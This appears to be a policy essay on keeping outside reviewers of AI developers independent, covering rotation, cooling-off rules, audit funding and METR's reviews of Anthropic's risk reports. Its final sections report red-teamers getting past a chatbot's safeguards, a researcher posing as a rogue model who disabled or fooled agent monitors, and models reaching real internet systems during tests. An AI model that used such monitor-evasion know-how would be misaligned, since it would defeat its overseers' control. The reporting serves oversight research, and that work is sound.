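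The contrast with China is easier to interpret. A new partner inherits the firm's files and can ask colleagues about last year's odd invoice, while a new firm starts with much less. Yet regulators differ on who must rotate. In *Empirical evidence*, Pettinicchio (2020) reports that American rules require only partners to rotate, while European rules require both partners and firms to do so. He warns that two layers of rotation may leave auditors with less reason to learn about a client. Florio (2024) reviews 128 empirical studies from this debate in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*.

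For an AI institute, this suggests rotating people inside the organisation before replacing the organisation itself. The institute can also easily reproduce the final-year effect by naming a reviewer's successor several months before the handover and telling both of them that the successor will rerun some of the old tests.

If reviewers need time to learn, they lose a larger share of a short term than of a long one. An evaluator who takes six months to understand a developer's systems, and works at half her usual effectiveness until then, loses the equivalent of three months' work. That is an eighth of a two-year term, a quarter of a one-year term, and half of a six-month term, which some podestà served.

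The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits resident inspectors at nuclear power plants to seven years at one site, to keep them objective. Inspectors who reach the limit can move to another plant, so the regulator keeps their skills. Seven years makes sense at a plant whose reactor will hardly change in that time. Knowledge of a particular AI system goes out of date faster, so rotation sacrifices less expertise, but friendships with the developer's staff last just as long.

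### Whether the hope of a job makes reviewers lenient

None of this stops a reviewer from thinking about her next employer, and the common fear is that she will go easy on companies that might hire her. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found good evidence of this at the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether inventions deserve patents and some later join the law firms that represent inventors. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of the leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. The patents also seem to have been worse, since later inventors cited them less.

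In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal reached a more hopeful conclusion about lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which prosecutes accounting fraud in the civil courts. They followed the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 cases. Overall, the prospect of a job at a private law firm was associated with tougher enforcement, perhaps because lawyers can impress future employers by winning hard cases. They also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington and in cases where the defending law firm employed many former SEC staff.

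The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on which skills the employer wants and can observe. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants good litigators, and it can see how well an SEC lawyer litigates in court. A patent examiner who rejects an application makes work for the applicant's law firm but shows it few skills it would pay for.

AI evaluation includes both looking for faults and advising on what to do about them. The Star reported in May 2026 that Xander Davies's red team at the British institute got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. A developer would be glad to hire someone who can do that, so ambition should make red-teamers try harder. Advising a government to delay a release may take just as much skill, but it costs the developer money and is unlikely to get anyone hired. Restrictions on future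 jobs should therefore fall mainly on the people who interpret results and recommend decisions, and more lightly on those who look for faults.

A red-teamer could keep her best discovery to herself and offer it to the developer at a job interview. An institute can make this harder by having testers log their attempts as they go.

### How many people a cooling-off rule needs

Every compulsory gap takes qualified people out of use. Let k be the number of reviewers' seats to fill, T the length of a term in years, and C the number of years a reviewer must then stay away. Each person is available for T years out of every T + C, so N people can fill N × T/(T + C) seats on average. To keep every seat filled, an institute needs:

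N ≥ k(1 + C/T)

An oversight body with three seats, two-year terms and a four-year cooling-off period needs 3 × (1 + 4/2), or nine people. The ratio of the cooling-off period to the term matters more than the length of either alone. The lead auditor of an American listed company serves for up to five years and then stays away for five, so each post needs only two people.

If only five qualified people exist, the same rule leaves the developer unreviewed in years five and six. Three people serve in the first two years and the other two in the next two, and then nobody is eligible until the first three can return. Staggering the terms would avoid a complete gap, but on average fewer than two of the three seats would be filled.

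The institute therefore has to relax something. The table shows what five people can manage.

| Fallback | What five people can manage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter gaps | Three seats, two-year terms, 16 months away | Ties have little time to weaken |
| Longer terms | Three seats, six-year terms, four years away | Reviewers have six years to grow close to the developer |
| Rotating the lead only | A new lead every two years, who can't lead again for at least four | Former leads return as ordinary members |
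| Rotating the developer | Two years at each of three developers, so four years away from each | Reviewers never leave the field |
| One outsider on each team | Two expert seats, two-year terms, three years away | The outsider knows less |

Shortening the cooling-off period is the simplest change, but it works only if terms are staggered so that one seat changes hands every eight months. If all three terms end on the same day, the institute needs three people who have completed the cooling-off period and has only two. Staggering also ensures that two of the three reviewers already know the developer.

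Rotating only the lead fits a field where few people can run a whole review. Three of the five would need to be able to lead. A departing lead who stayed on the team could easily go on running things, so the institute could also keep each one off the team for the next two years. That would still leave three people for the two ordinary seats.

When the three seats are at three different companies, rotating reviewers between developers requires by far the fewest people. One reviewer starts at each company, and all three move to the next company every two years. The institute needs three people instead of nine, and nobody returns to a company until four years after leaving it. The anti-corruption centre U4 describes a similar practice in some customs services, which move officials between offices at regular intervals. Three small AI labs could also share three outside reviewers, though none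 could afford to employ three on its own.

Developers may object to rotation because a reviewer who spent two years inside one company would bring knowledge of its secrets to a competitor. Strict confidentiality agreements would help, but she would still remember what she had seen, and the second company might worry that she will take its secrets to the third. Rotation also doesn't solve the problem of reviewers taking jobs at the companies they review, since any of the three could hire her.

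Adding an outsider is the only fallback in the table that also reduces correlated error, because the others keep using the same five experts. The outsider's seat also needs to rotate, but replacements are easier to find.

For an institute that covers several developers, the best combination is probably to rotate experts between them and put an outsider on each team. An institute that reviews only one developer can't rotate experts this way, so it should rotate the team lead and accept shorter gaps for everyone else.

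### Where reviewers go in the meantime

The formula assumes that people return to reviewing after a gap. But an expert who has to stop reviewing for four years still needs an income, and AI developers are the employers most eager to hire her. A long gap meant to protect her independence could lead her to work for one and return with a larger conflict of interest than she had when she left.

Many reviewers who finish a term won't return. With three seats and two-year terms, an average of 1.5 reviewers finish each year. If half of them never come back, the institute has to find a new qualified reviewer every 16 months to keep the seats filled.

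It can avoid much of this by giving people other work during the gap. A tester who has finished two years on one developer could spend the next two writing tests, training recruits or studying open models. She might also go on loan to another country's institute, as New Zealand's judges do in the Pacific. Staff already move between public bodies by choice. Friederike Grosse-Holz went from the British institute to the EU's AI Office, according to Transformer. Such moves keep skills in public service without creating a tie to a developer, although they spread one institute's methods, including any mistakes in them.

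### Tours of duty and moves to developers

Some staff at the British institute call their work there a "tour of duty", The Star reports, which implies that they will return to industry. Many gave up packages worth millions of dollars to join, and it would be unrealistic to expect them all to spend their careers there on a maximum salary of £145,000. A steady flow of people from the developers also brings knowledge that governments can't get otherwise.

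To limit conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors, with narrower roles for recent employees where the pool of qualified people is too small. The rules governments have adopted for AI are weaker. The EU's 2025 regulation on its Scientific Panel bars members from working for AI providers during their term, but does little to prevent them from starting such a job the week after it ends.

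General ethics rules for public servants fill some of the gap. US federal employees, including CAISI's staff, are normally expected to stay out of matters involving a former employer for one year if their impartiality could reasonably be questioned, unless their agency authorises them to take part. They must also stay out of matters affecting a company once they start negotiating for a job there. In Britain, the government can delay or restrict a senior civil servant's move to an outside job for up to two years.

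A year is a long time in AI, but a fixed waiting period is a poor way to stop people from reviewing their own work. An engineer who designed a safeguard should not judge it even three years later if the developer still uses it. She could reasonably judge a new model that uses none of her work much sooner, provided she has sold her shares in the company. A sensible rule for reviewers who come from a developer would combine a short wait before they review their former employer with a permanent bar on reviewing anything they built themselves.

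The length of the cooling-off period for departing staff has to be weighed against its effect on recruitment. A tester who could earn $1 million a year at a developer would lose about $800,000 by spending a year on her institute salary instead, and the full million if nobody paid her. Many good candidates would refuse a government job on those terms. Paying people while they wait would help a little, though they would still give up most of what they could earn. If 25 of the British institute's hundred or so technical staff left in a year, a rate like that of Iceland's bank supervisor in 2005, paying each of them the maximum salary for 12 months would cost about £3.6 million. The institute could afford this, since it is roughly 5% of its annual budget.

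A narrower bar would be less of a burden on everyone. The institute could apply it only to developers whose releases a person had helped to judge in the previous year, leaving her free to join any other company at once. This would work well for someone who had covered one developer but badly for a tester who had rotated through three, because frequent rotation, which is meant to stop testers growing too friendly with developers, leaves them fewer possible employers when they leave. The institute could reduce this problem by keeping the look-back period shorter than each posting, so that a tester who moves every two years is normally barred from only one developer at a time.

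The length of a posting should also fit the schedule of reviews. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine things that change slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture, once or twice a year, and to carry out extra reviews when the company trains or releases a model. A reviewer on a two-year posting would see two to four of the regular reviews, enough to tell whether the company had kept the previous year's promises. She should not hand over to a successor during a major release, when the newcomer would have the least time to learn and the developer would have the most to gain from the newcomer's inexperience.

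## How outside reviewers are chosen, paid and checked

An evaluator who has served her cooling-off period and owns no shares in any AI company can still depend on the developer she is reviewing. The developer often chooses and pays her firm, decides what to show it, and can hire a different one next time.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims rest entirely on the companies' own tests or on assessors the companies picked. That fairly describes the commercial market, but "entirely" is too strong because government institutes also test models. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN expects people to doubt any evaluator's impartiality in what he calls "a pay-for-play business". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, thinks being purely independent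 is "nearly impossible" for now.

Codes of conduct help only a little. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that evaluators' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Better drafting could fix those gaps, but his complaint about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator who hopes the developer will invite her back has a reason to please it, even if she discloses this. To remove that reason, someone other than the developer would have to invite the evaluators.

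California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory (Johnson 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). But a developer that has to buy an audit can still shop around for a lenient auditor, as factories in western India did for years.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to commission an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in its air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. No auditor could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

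Regulators, auditors and factory owners all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 factories subject to these audits in two industrial regions and randomly chose 233 to follow new rules for two years. The other 240 carried on as before.

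Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited factories of this kind, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

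Towards the end, the researchers also had the colleges take readings at a sample of factories under the old rules. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. The pattern was especially clear for particulates, the fine soot and dust from boilers. Only 7% of the auditors' particulate readings were above the limit, compared with 59% of the colleges' readings. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

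Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though a suspicious number of particulate readings still fell just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new ones. The improvement therefore didn't come from finding more honest auditors, which is encouraging for a field with few reviewers to choose from.

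Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Accurate reports probably changed what factories did only where they had reason to fear the regulator's response. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities over 70% of the time when its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the reading was below 1.5 times the limit.

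### What the experiment leaves unclear

The four changes were tested together because the sample was too small to test each one separately, so random assignment might account for most of the effect or almost none of it.

Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old rules after the colleges rechecked one of their clients in that group. These are only hints, because the researchers didn't randomise either change and something else could explain the results.

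Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the package depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a side payment from the factory, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if auditors weren't randomly assigned. This is plausible, and a government that copied only the cheapest part shouldn't expect the same results.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They tentatively estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300.

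The reform is harder to apply to AI than to pollution. A second team can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later. Rerunning an AI evaluator's tests can expose invented or careless results, but it can't reveal a danger that neither team tested for.

Rechecks also work best on people who produce many results. A Gujarat auditor took dozens of readings, so a 20% chance of a recheck on each would soon expose a habitual liar. An AI evaluator who carries out three reviews a year, each with the same 20% chance, has a 51% chance (0.8³) of going the whole year without a recheck. Rerunning a fifth of the tests in every review would work better.

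Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas a government might find five firms able to test a frontier AI model for dangerous abilities.

### Nuclear regulators who review one another

When outsiders are that scarce, people in the same line of work can review each other. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, organises such reviews for national regulators. A government asks for a mission, its regulator assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards, and a team made up mainly of regulators from other countries visits to check. A mission usually involves 8 to 20 reviewers for 5 to 15 days, with several preparatory meetings and a follow-up visit, according to the IAEA's *Peer Review Service*. NucNet's *The key role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service* reports that EU countries must complete a peer review every ten years.

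Review by visiting regulators takes a lot of expert time. NEI Magazine's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* describes a team of 20 senior regulators from 17 countries, plus four IAEA staff, who spent 12 days in China. That is 240 person-days for the visiting regulators alone, not counting preparation. Most AI institutes would struggle to lend even three or four people for 12 days.

Twenty experts on an Integrated Regulatory Review Service mission spent two weeks at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2010 and produced two recommendations, 20 suggestions and a list of 25 good practices. Five experts came back in 2014 and closed one of the recommendations and 19 of the suggestions. The agency finished work on the other recommendation in 2018. Gavrilas (2024) reported these results to the agency's commissioners in *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results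 and Recommendation*.

The twenty-five compliments and two recommendations could mean that the American regulator was very good or that the reviewers were being polite. They had reasons to be polite, because their own agencies host the same kind of mission and a harsh reviewer's agency may later be reviewed itself. The host country also pays the team's travel costs and agrees the scope with the IAEA. In 2010 the Americans limited the review to operating reactors because they thought a full one would be too burdensome.

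When the agency's staff considered another mission in 2024, they recommended a review of how the agency regulates radioactive materials. They advised leaving out advanced reactors under every option, partly because the IAEA had no standards specific to them. AI institutes would face this problem constantly, since the newest models have the fewest agreed standards. A visiting team could usefully check whether an institute records its tests properly and manages conflicts of interest, but it would have much less basis for judging a new test for a new danger.

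A mission also can't make a country act on its findings. In January 2016 an IAEA team told Japan to strengthen its nuclear inspections. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the team, said an IAEA mission had raised the same issue nine years earlier, in 2007, and Japan had never acted on it, according to *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). The Fukushima disaster happened between the two missions, though it would be unfair to blame it on one ignored finding. The IAEA only encourages countries to invite a follow-up mission within four years. AI institutes that review each other could agree in advance to answer every finding publicly within, say, three months.

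### Swapping reviews, or forming a ring

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the international body for auditors who check their own organisation's controls, requires someone from outside the organisation to assess each internal audit department at least once every five years. Departments in different organisations can assess one another to save money. The institute accepts reciprocal reviews among three or more departments, but it doesn't regard two departments that review each other as independent.

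The danger in a swap is retaliation. If institute A writes a harsh report on institute B, B can write a harsh one on A. In a ring, where A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A, B would have to persuade C to retaliate for it. A ring protects less well against leniency, because all three could still decide to go easy on each other.

A three-way rotation takes no more expert time than a swap between two institutes, because each institute still carries out one review and receives one. If a review takes four people two weeks, each institute lends eight person-weeks either way. The main difficulty is finding a third institute that knows enough about the subject.

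If five institutes draw lots to decide who reviews whom, with none reviewing itself, two institutes end up reviewing each other in 20 of the 44 possible results. To avoid this, the organiser should draw lots for the order of a single ring, in which each institute reviews the next and the last reviews the first. Five institutes can form 24 such rings, enough to use a different one each time.

### Rival weapons laboratories

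The United States stopped testing nuclear explosives in 1992. Since then the two laboratories that design them, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have had to judge whether ageing weapons still work without being able to test one. Few people are qualified to do this and almost all of it is secret, so the laboratories rely heavily on reviewing each other's work. An outside committee assessed how well this works in the National Academies' report *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). The committee found peer review there "healthy and robust", but wanted the laboratories to write down when a review is necessary and who should take part.

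Under a programme that began in 2008, each laboratory's director gets an assessment of that laboratory's weapons from a team at the other. The team uses its own computer models, which matters more than its separate location. The two laboratories had long disagreed about how plutonium behaves under extreme conditions because they had approached the question in very different ways. Comparing each approach with the data resolved some of the disagreements and improved both laboratories' models.

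The reviews take considerable work. Each laboratory takes part in about 800 a year, more than three every working day, and about half include someone from outside the laboratory. In the 1990s the laboratories tried a more thorough process, in which two separate teams spent years examining a single type of warhead. They later replaced it with smaller reviews that people found less cumbersome.

The laboratories have also tried both gentle and confrontational reviews. In the programme that began in 2008, a laboratory's director chooses which issues the other laboratory examines and receives the findings. No funding depends on them. Directors credit the programme's success to there being "no winner and no loser", according to the National Academies. Scientists can be frank with one another, but the director has the most to lose from a bad finding and also decides what to do about it. He must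 take the findings into account in a yearly letter on the state of the weapons.

The confrontational version was a contest to design a new warhead. Each laboratory criticised the other's design at a large meeting in front of officials from the military and the nuclear weapons agency. Both designs improved, but the contest left the laboratories with resentment and mistrust that still lingered in 2015. The National Academies recommended that in future the scientists criticise each other's work among themselves, with a chance to respond, before anyone presents the results to outside officials.

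That order would suit AI institutes too, provided the private stage has a deadline and the reviewers keep control of the final report. Otherwise the institute under review could use the private stage to negotiate away the worst findings.

Some observers worried that the laboratories were becoming too alike, because staff moved between them and officials encouraged them to share computer codes. Two of the most useful contributions came from outsiders. At Sandia, a third laboratory, which makes the non-nuclear parts, a British reviewer who had never worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error that in-house reviews had missed. Someone who knew about nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages. Both cases support putting an outsider on an AI review team, though the laboratories chose them as success stories and nobody counted how many outsiders found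 nothing.

The same government owns both laboratories, so neither loses customers by approving the other's weapon. An AI developer that reviewed a rival's model could profit by delaying its release or by learning how the model works. This kind of review should therefore work better between government institutes than between companies.

### Four ways to pay and assign AI auditors

Reviews among institutes don't solve the problem of the private evaluator whom a developer can drop. Several proposals would put someone between the two.

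The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to create a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits. Developers that opt in would pay fees to support the auditors. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest a contribution of 0.05% of what a company invests in general-purpose AI, which they put at $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. The lower figure is about as much as CAISI gets from Congress in a year.

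A government could also make such a payment compulsory. The euro area's largest banks already pay for their own supervision this way.

The fourth possibility is to involve insurers. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge much less to AI developers that pass a credible outside assessment. Combining insurance with inspection has a long history. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed someone, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the TÜV inspection companies.

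| Scheme | Does it cut dependence on the developer? | Does it work with five qualified firms? | Who watches the assigner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal clearinghouse | Mostly, but developers can stay out | Yes, if accreditation doesn't exclude too many | Congress, though the White House may interfere |
| Pooled fund | It cuts dependence on any one developer, but not on developers as a group | Yes, with frequent repeat meetings | The non-profit's board, with advice from industry |
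| Compulsory levy | More than the others, since no developer can stop paying | Yes, and some of the money could train more people | The legislature and public auditors |
| Insurers | Partly, since an insurer also wants to keep its customer | Poorly, as insurers would compete for the same five | Insurance supervisors |

An opt-in clearinghouse has the same weakness as voluntary testing. A developer that expects a bad report can decline to join, and one that gets a bad report can leave. The government could make leaving expensive by buying AI only from members.

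The pooled fund is vulnerable if developers all dislike the same evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money, and they want the non-profit to take advice from industry and civil society. If every large developer complained that one firm was too slow or too alarmist, the non-profit might quietly stop choosing it. Koivula and Tlaie ask for a protected channel for assessors to report interference, but a firm that had stopped getting work would have trouble proving why.

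When a levy funds the assessor, the developer can't threaten to stop paying, but it can still withhold its worst results from an assessor it didn't choose. All of these schemes therefore need rules about access as well as money.

Insurers have a better reason than most to want the truth, because they pay if something goes wrong. But an insurer cares only about the losses it covers. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that the global scale of AI risks makes insurance difficult, and argue that insurance would need strong liability laws. Insurers are probably more useful for everyday failures, such as a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, than for catastrophes.

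### Assigning reviews among five firms

Random assignment, like rotation, works much less well when there are few firms to draw from. Suppose a developer releases four models a year and an assigner draws one of five firms for each. The developer will meet each firm about once every 15 months, often enough to remember which ones were lenient. If the assigner excludes two firms because their founders used to work for the developer, and a third because it did the last review, only two remain, and the developer has an even chance of guessing which one will be drawn. If the review must cover biological risks and one of those two doesn't test for them, the developer will know which firm is coming.

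The assigner can't easily punish bad work either. Gujarat's regulator could threaten to ban an auditor because it had dozens of others. An assigner with only five firms would lose a fifth of its capacity by banning one, and the firms know this, so they have less reason to believe the threat. A cut in pay for inaccurate work is more believable. But Gujarat's formula ranked auditors against one another, so a quarter of them got the lowest rate however accurate they all were. With five firms, each should be paid according to a fixed standard of accuracy.

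These schemes would work better if they also increased the number of firms. According to Fathom, a large company that needs an evaluator today calls one of a few well-known firms, and newcomers have no recognised way to prove their competence. The Federation of American Scientists hopes that accreditation and steady funding would bring in new auditors. But accreditation could keep them out if the government required a long record of frontier reviews, which only the existing firms have.

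### Watching the assigner

In Gujarat the researchers randomly assigned the auditors themselves, and they had no preference about which auditor went to which factory. A permanent assigner might have one, and could send a politically favoured company's model to the most lenient of the five firms while making the choice look random.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence, and that this is a reason for agencies to oversee private auditors instead of doing the audits themselves. But a federal clearinghouse could face the same influence, and the White House's removal of CAISSI directors suggests this is a realistic worry.

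Others want more supervision of the auditors. Desai (2026), in a *Schellman CEO* opinion piece on the White House's AI accord, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain if accreditation became compulsory. A bill in the California Legislature (2025) would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and pay a fee, and would let the public report an auditor's misconduct. This would help catch a dishonest auditor, but not an assigner who steers work towards a lenient one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

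Supervising the lottery that assigns firms to models doesn't require more scarce experts, because people can check a lottery without understanding AI. The assigner can publish its rules for excluding firms before each draw, hold the draw in public, and list every assignment and exclusion with the reason. An ordinary government auditor could then spot a firm that never gets the difficult models.

Rechecking the evaluators' tests takes expertise. In Gujarat, the colleges that did it could never compete for the audits they checked, so they had nothing to gain from making an auditor look good or bad. With only five firms, an assigner will be tempted to have them recheck one another, which would again let them swap favours. A university group or another country's institute would be better, as long as it doesn't take assignments itself. It would need fewer people than a whole review does, because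 it would repeat only a sample of the tests.

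## Outside review of AI developers so far

No clearinghouse or pooled fund assigns reviewers to AI developers yet. Developers mostly invite their own reviewers, and METR has done much of the published review work. Its reviews from 2025 and 2026 are the best evidence of how much an outsider can learn when the developer decides what to show.

### What outside reviewers do

The most familiar kind of outside review is testing a model before release. The developer gives an evaluator early access, and the evaluator has the model attempt tasks to find out what it can do. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way (METR, 2026). Such a test reveals little about how the developer uses the model internally.

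Reviewers also check written arguments. Anthropic publishes risk reports which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and a reviewer judges whether the evidence supports that conclusion. This needs few people, but the reviewer sees only the report and can't find data that the company left out.

An audit of company practice can reveal things that a reviewer would probably not learn from a written description. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Posing as a rogue model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

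A reviewer can also assess several companies at once, which makes it less dependent on the goodwill of any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission.

### Four levels of assurance

Some of these jobs require the reviewer to trust the company much more than others do. Brundage and colleagues rank reviews by how much trust they require, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

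Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of January 2026 at AAL-1, where the reviewer can speak mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the reviewer sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, reviewers would assume even less, and at AAL-4 they could rule out serious deception, but neither level is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

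The level describes how thorough the review was, so a dangerous model could have an AAL-2 review while a harmless one has only an AAL-1 review. A minister who reads that a model "passed an independent audit" should ask what level the audit was before asking what it found.

Most of the year's reviews are still at AAL-1, and no review has come close to AAL-3. METR spent weeks inside Anthropic on a review that was closer to AAL-2 in depth, but it covered only one safeguard at one company.

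### METR's October review of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times before October 2026. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, and METR agreed that the risk was very low.

METR's review the next spring was harsher. METR (2026) examined the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

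Anthropic's next report, in August, ran to 186 pages. Its rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from most other kinds of misalignment.

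On 20 October, METR gave its verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

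METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read all 186 public pages would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, and could not have known that without METR. This is a strong argument for outside review even when the reviewer sees only one document.

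METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement. If a model is safe because its safeguards work, its successor may be safe too, but if it is safe because it isn't very capable, that finding becomes less reassuring as models improve. The review covered models as of July and appeared about 14 weeks later. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions fail. A finding that depends on limited capabilities should lapse as soon as the developer has a clearly more capable model.

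A review based only on a company's document will also miss problems the company itself has missed. The August report disclosed that one of Anthropic's classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. A reviewer who had only the previous report could not have found it.

### More access, then more redactions

Five days before METR published that review, Anthropic announced much better terms for later ones. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team, work with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and early talks with Hugging Face. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact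 certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

In November, METR published a review of another part of the August report. The same month, it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

| | October review of misalignment | November work on AI research |
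|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | The internal risk report | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Veto and redact | Redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed-up |
| METR's view of the risk | Low, mainly because capabilities were limited | Low for the July models, though they may have crossed an early-warning threshold |

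With deeper access, METR had more to report, including more that Anthropic chose to redact. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers, a reasonable concern when the subject is how to do AI research faster. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that most of the best evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly, and METR itself thought much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

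METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) contains the threshold finding, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains what METR could add by seeing the private version. Anthropic's public report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Privately, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but only someone with both versions could tell how close the estimate was to two.

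Preparing evidence for an outsider can also expose problems that the company missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had reached real systems on the internet, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to give METR, staff discovered a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth case from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

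Six people could not have done that search by hand, because reading 481 million transcripts at 100 per person per day would take them about 2,200 years. Even evaluators with an employee's access have to rely on the developer's search tools, or bring their own, to decide what to read.

### METR's money and its ties

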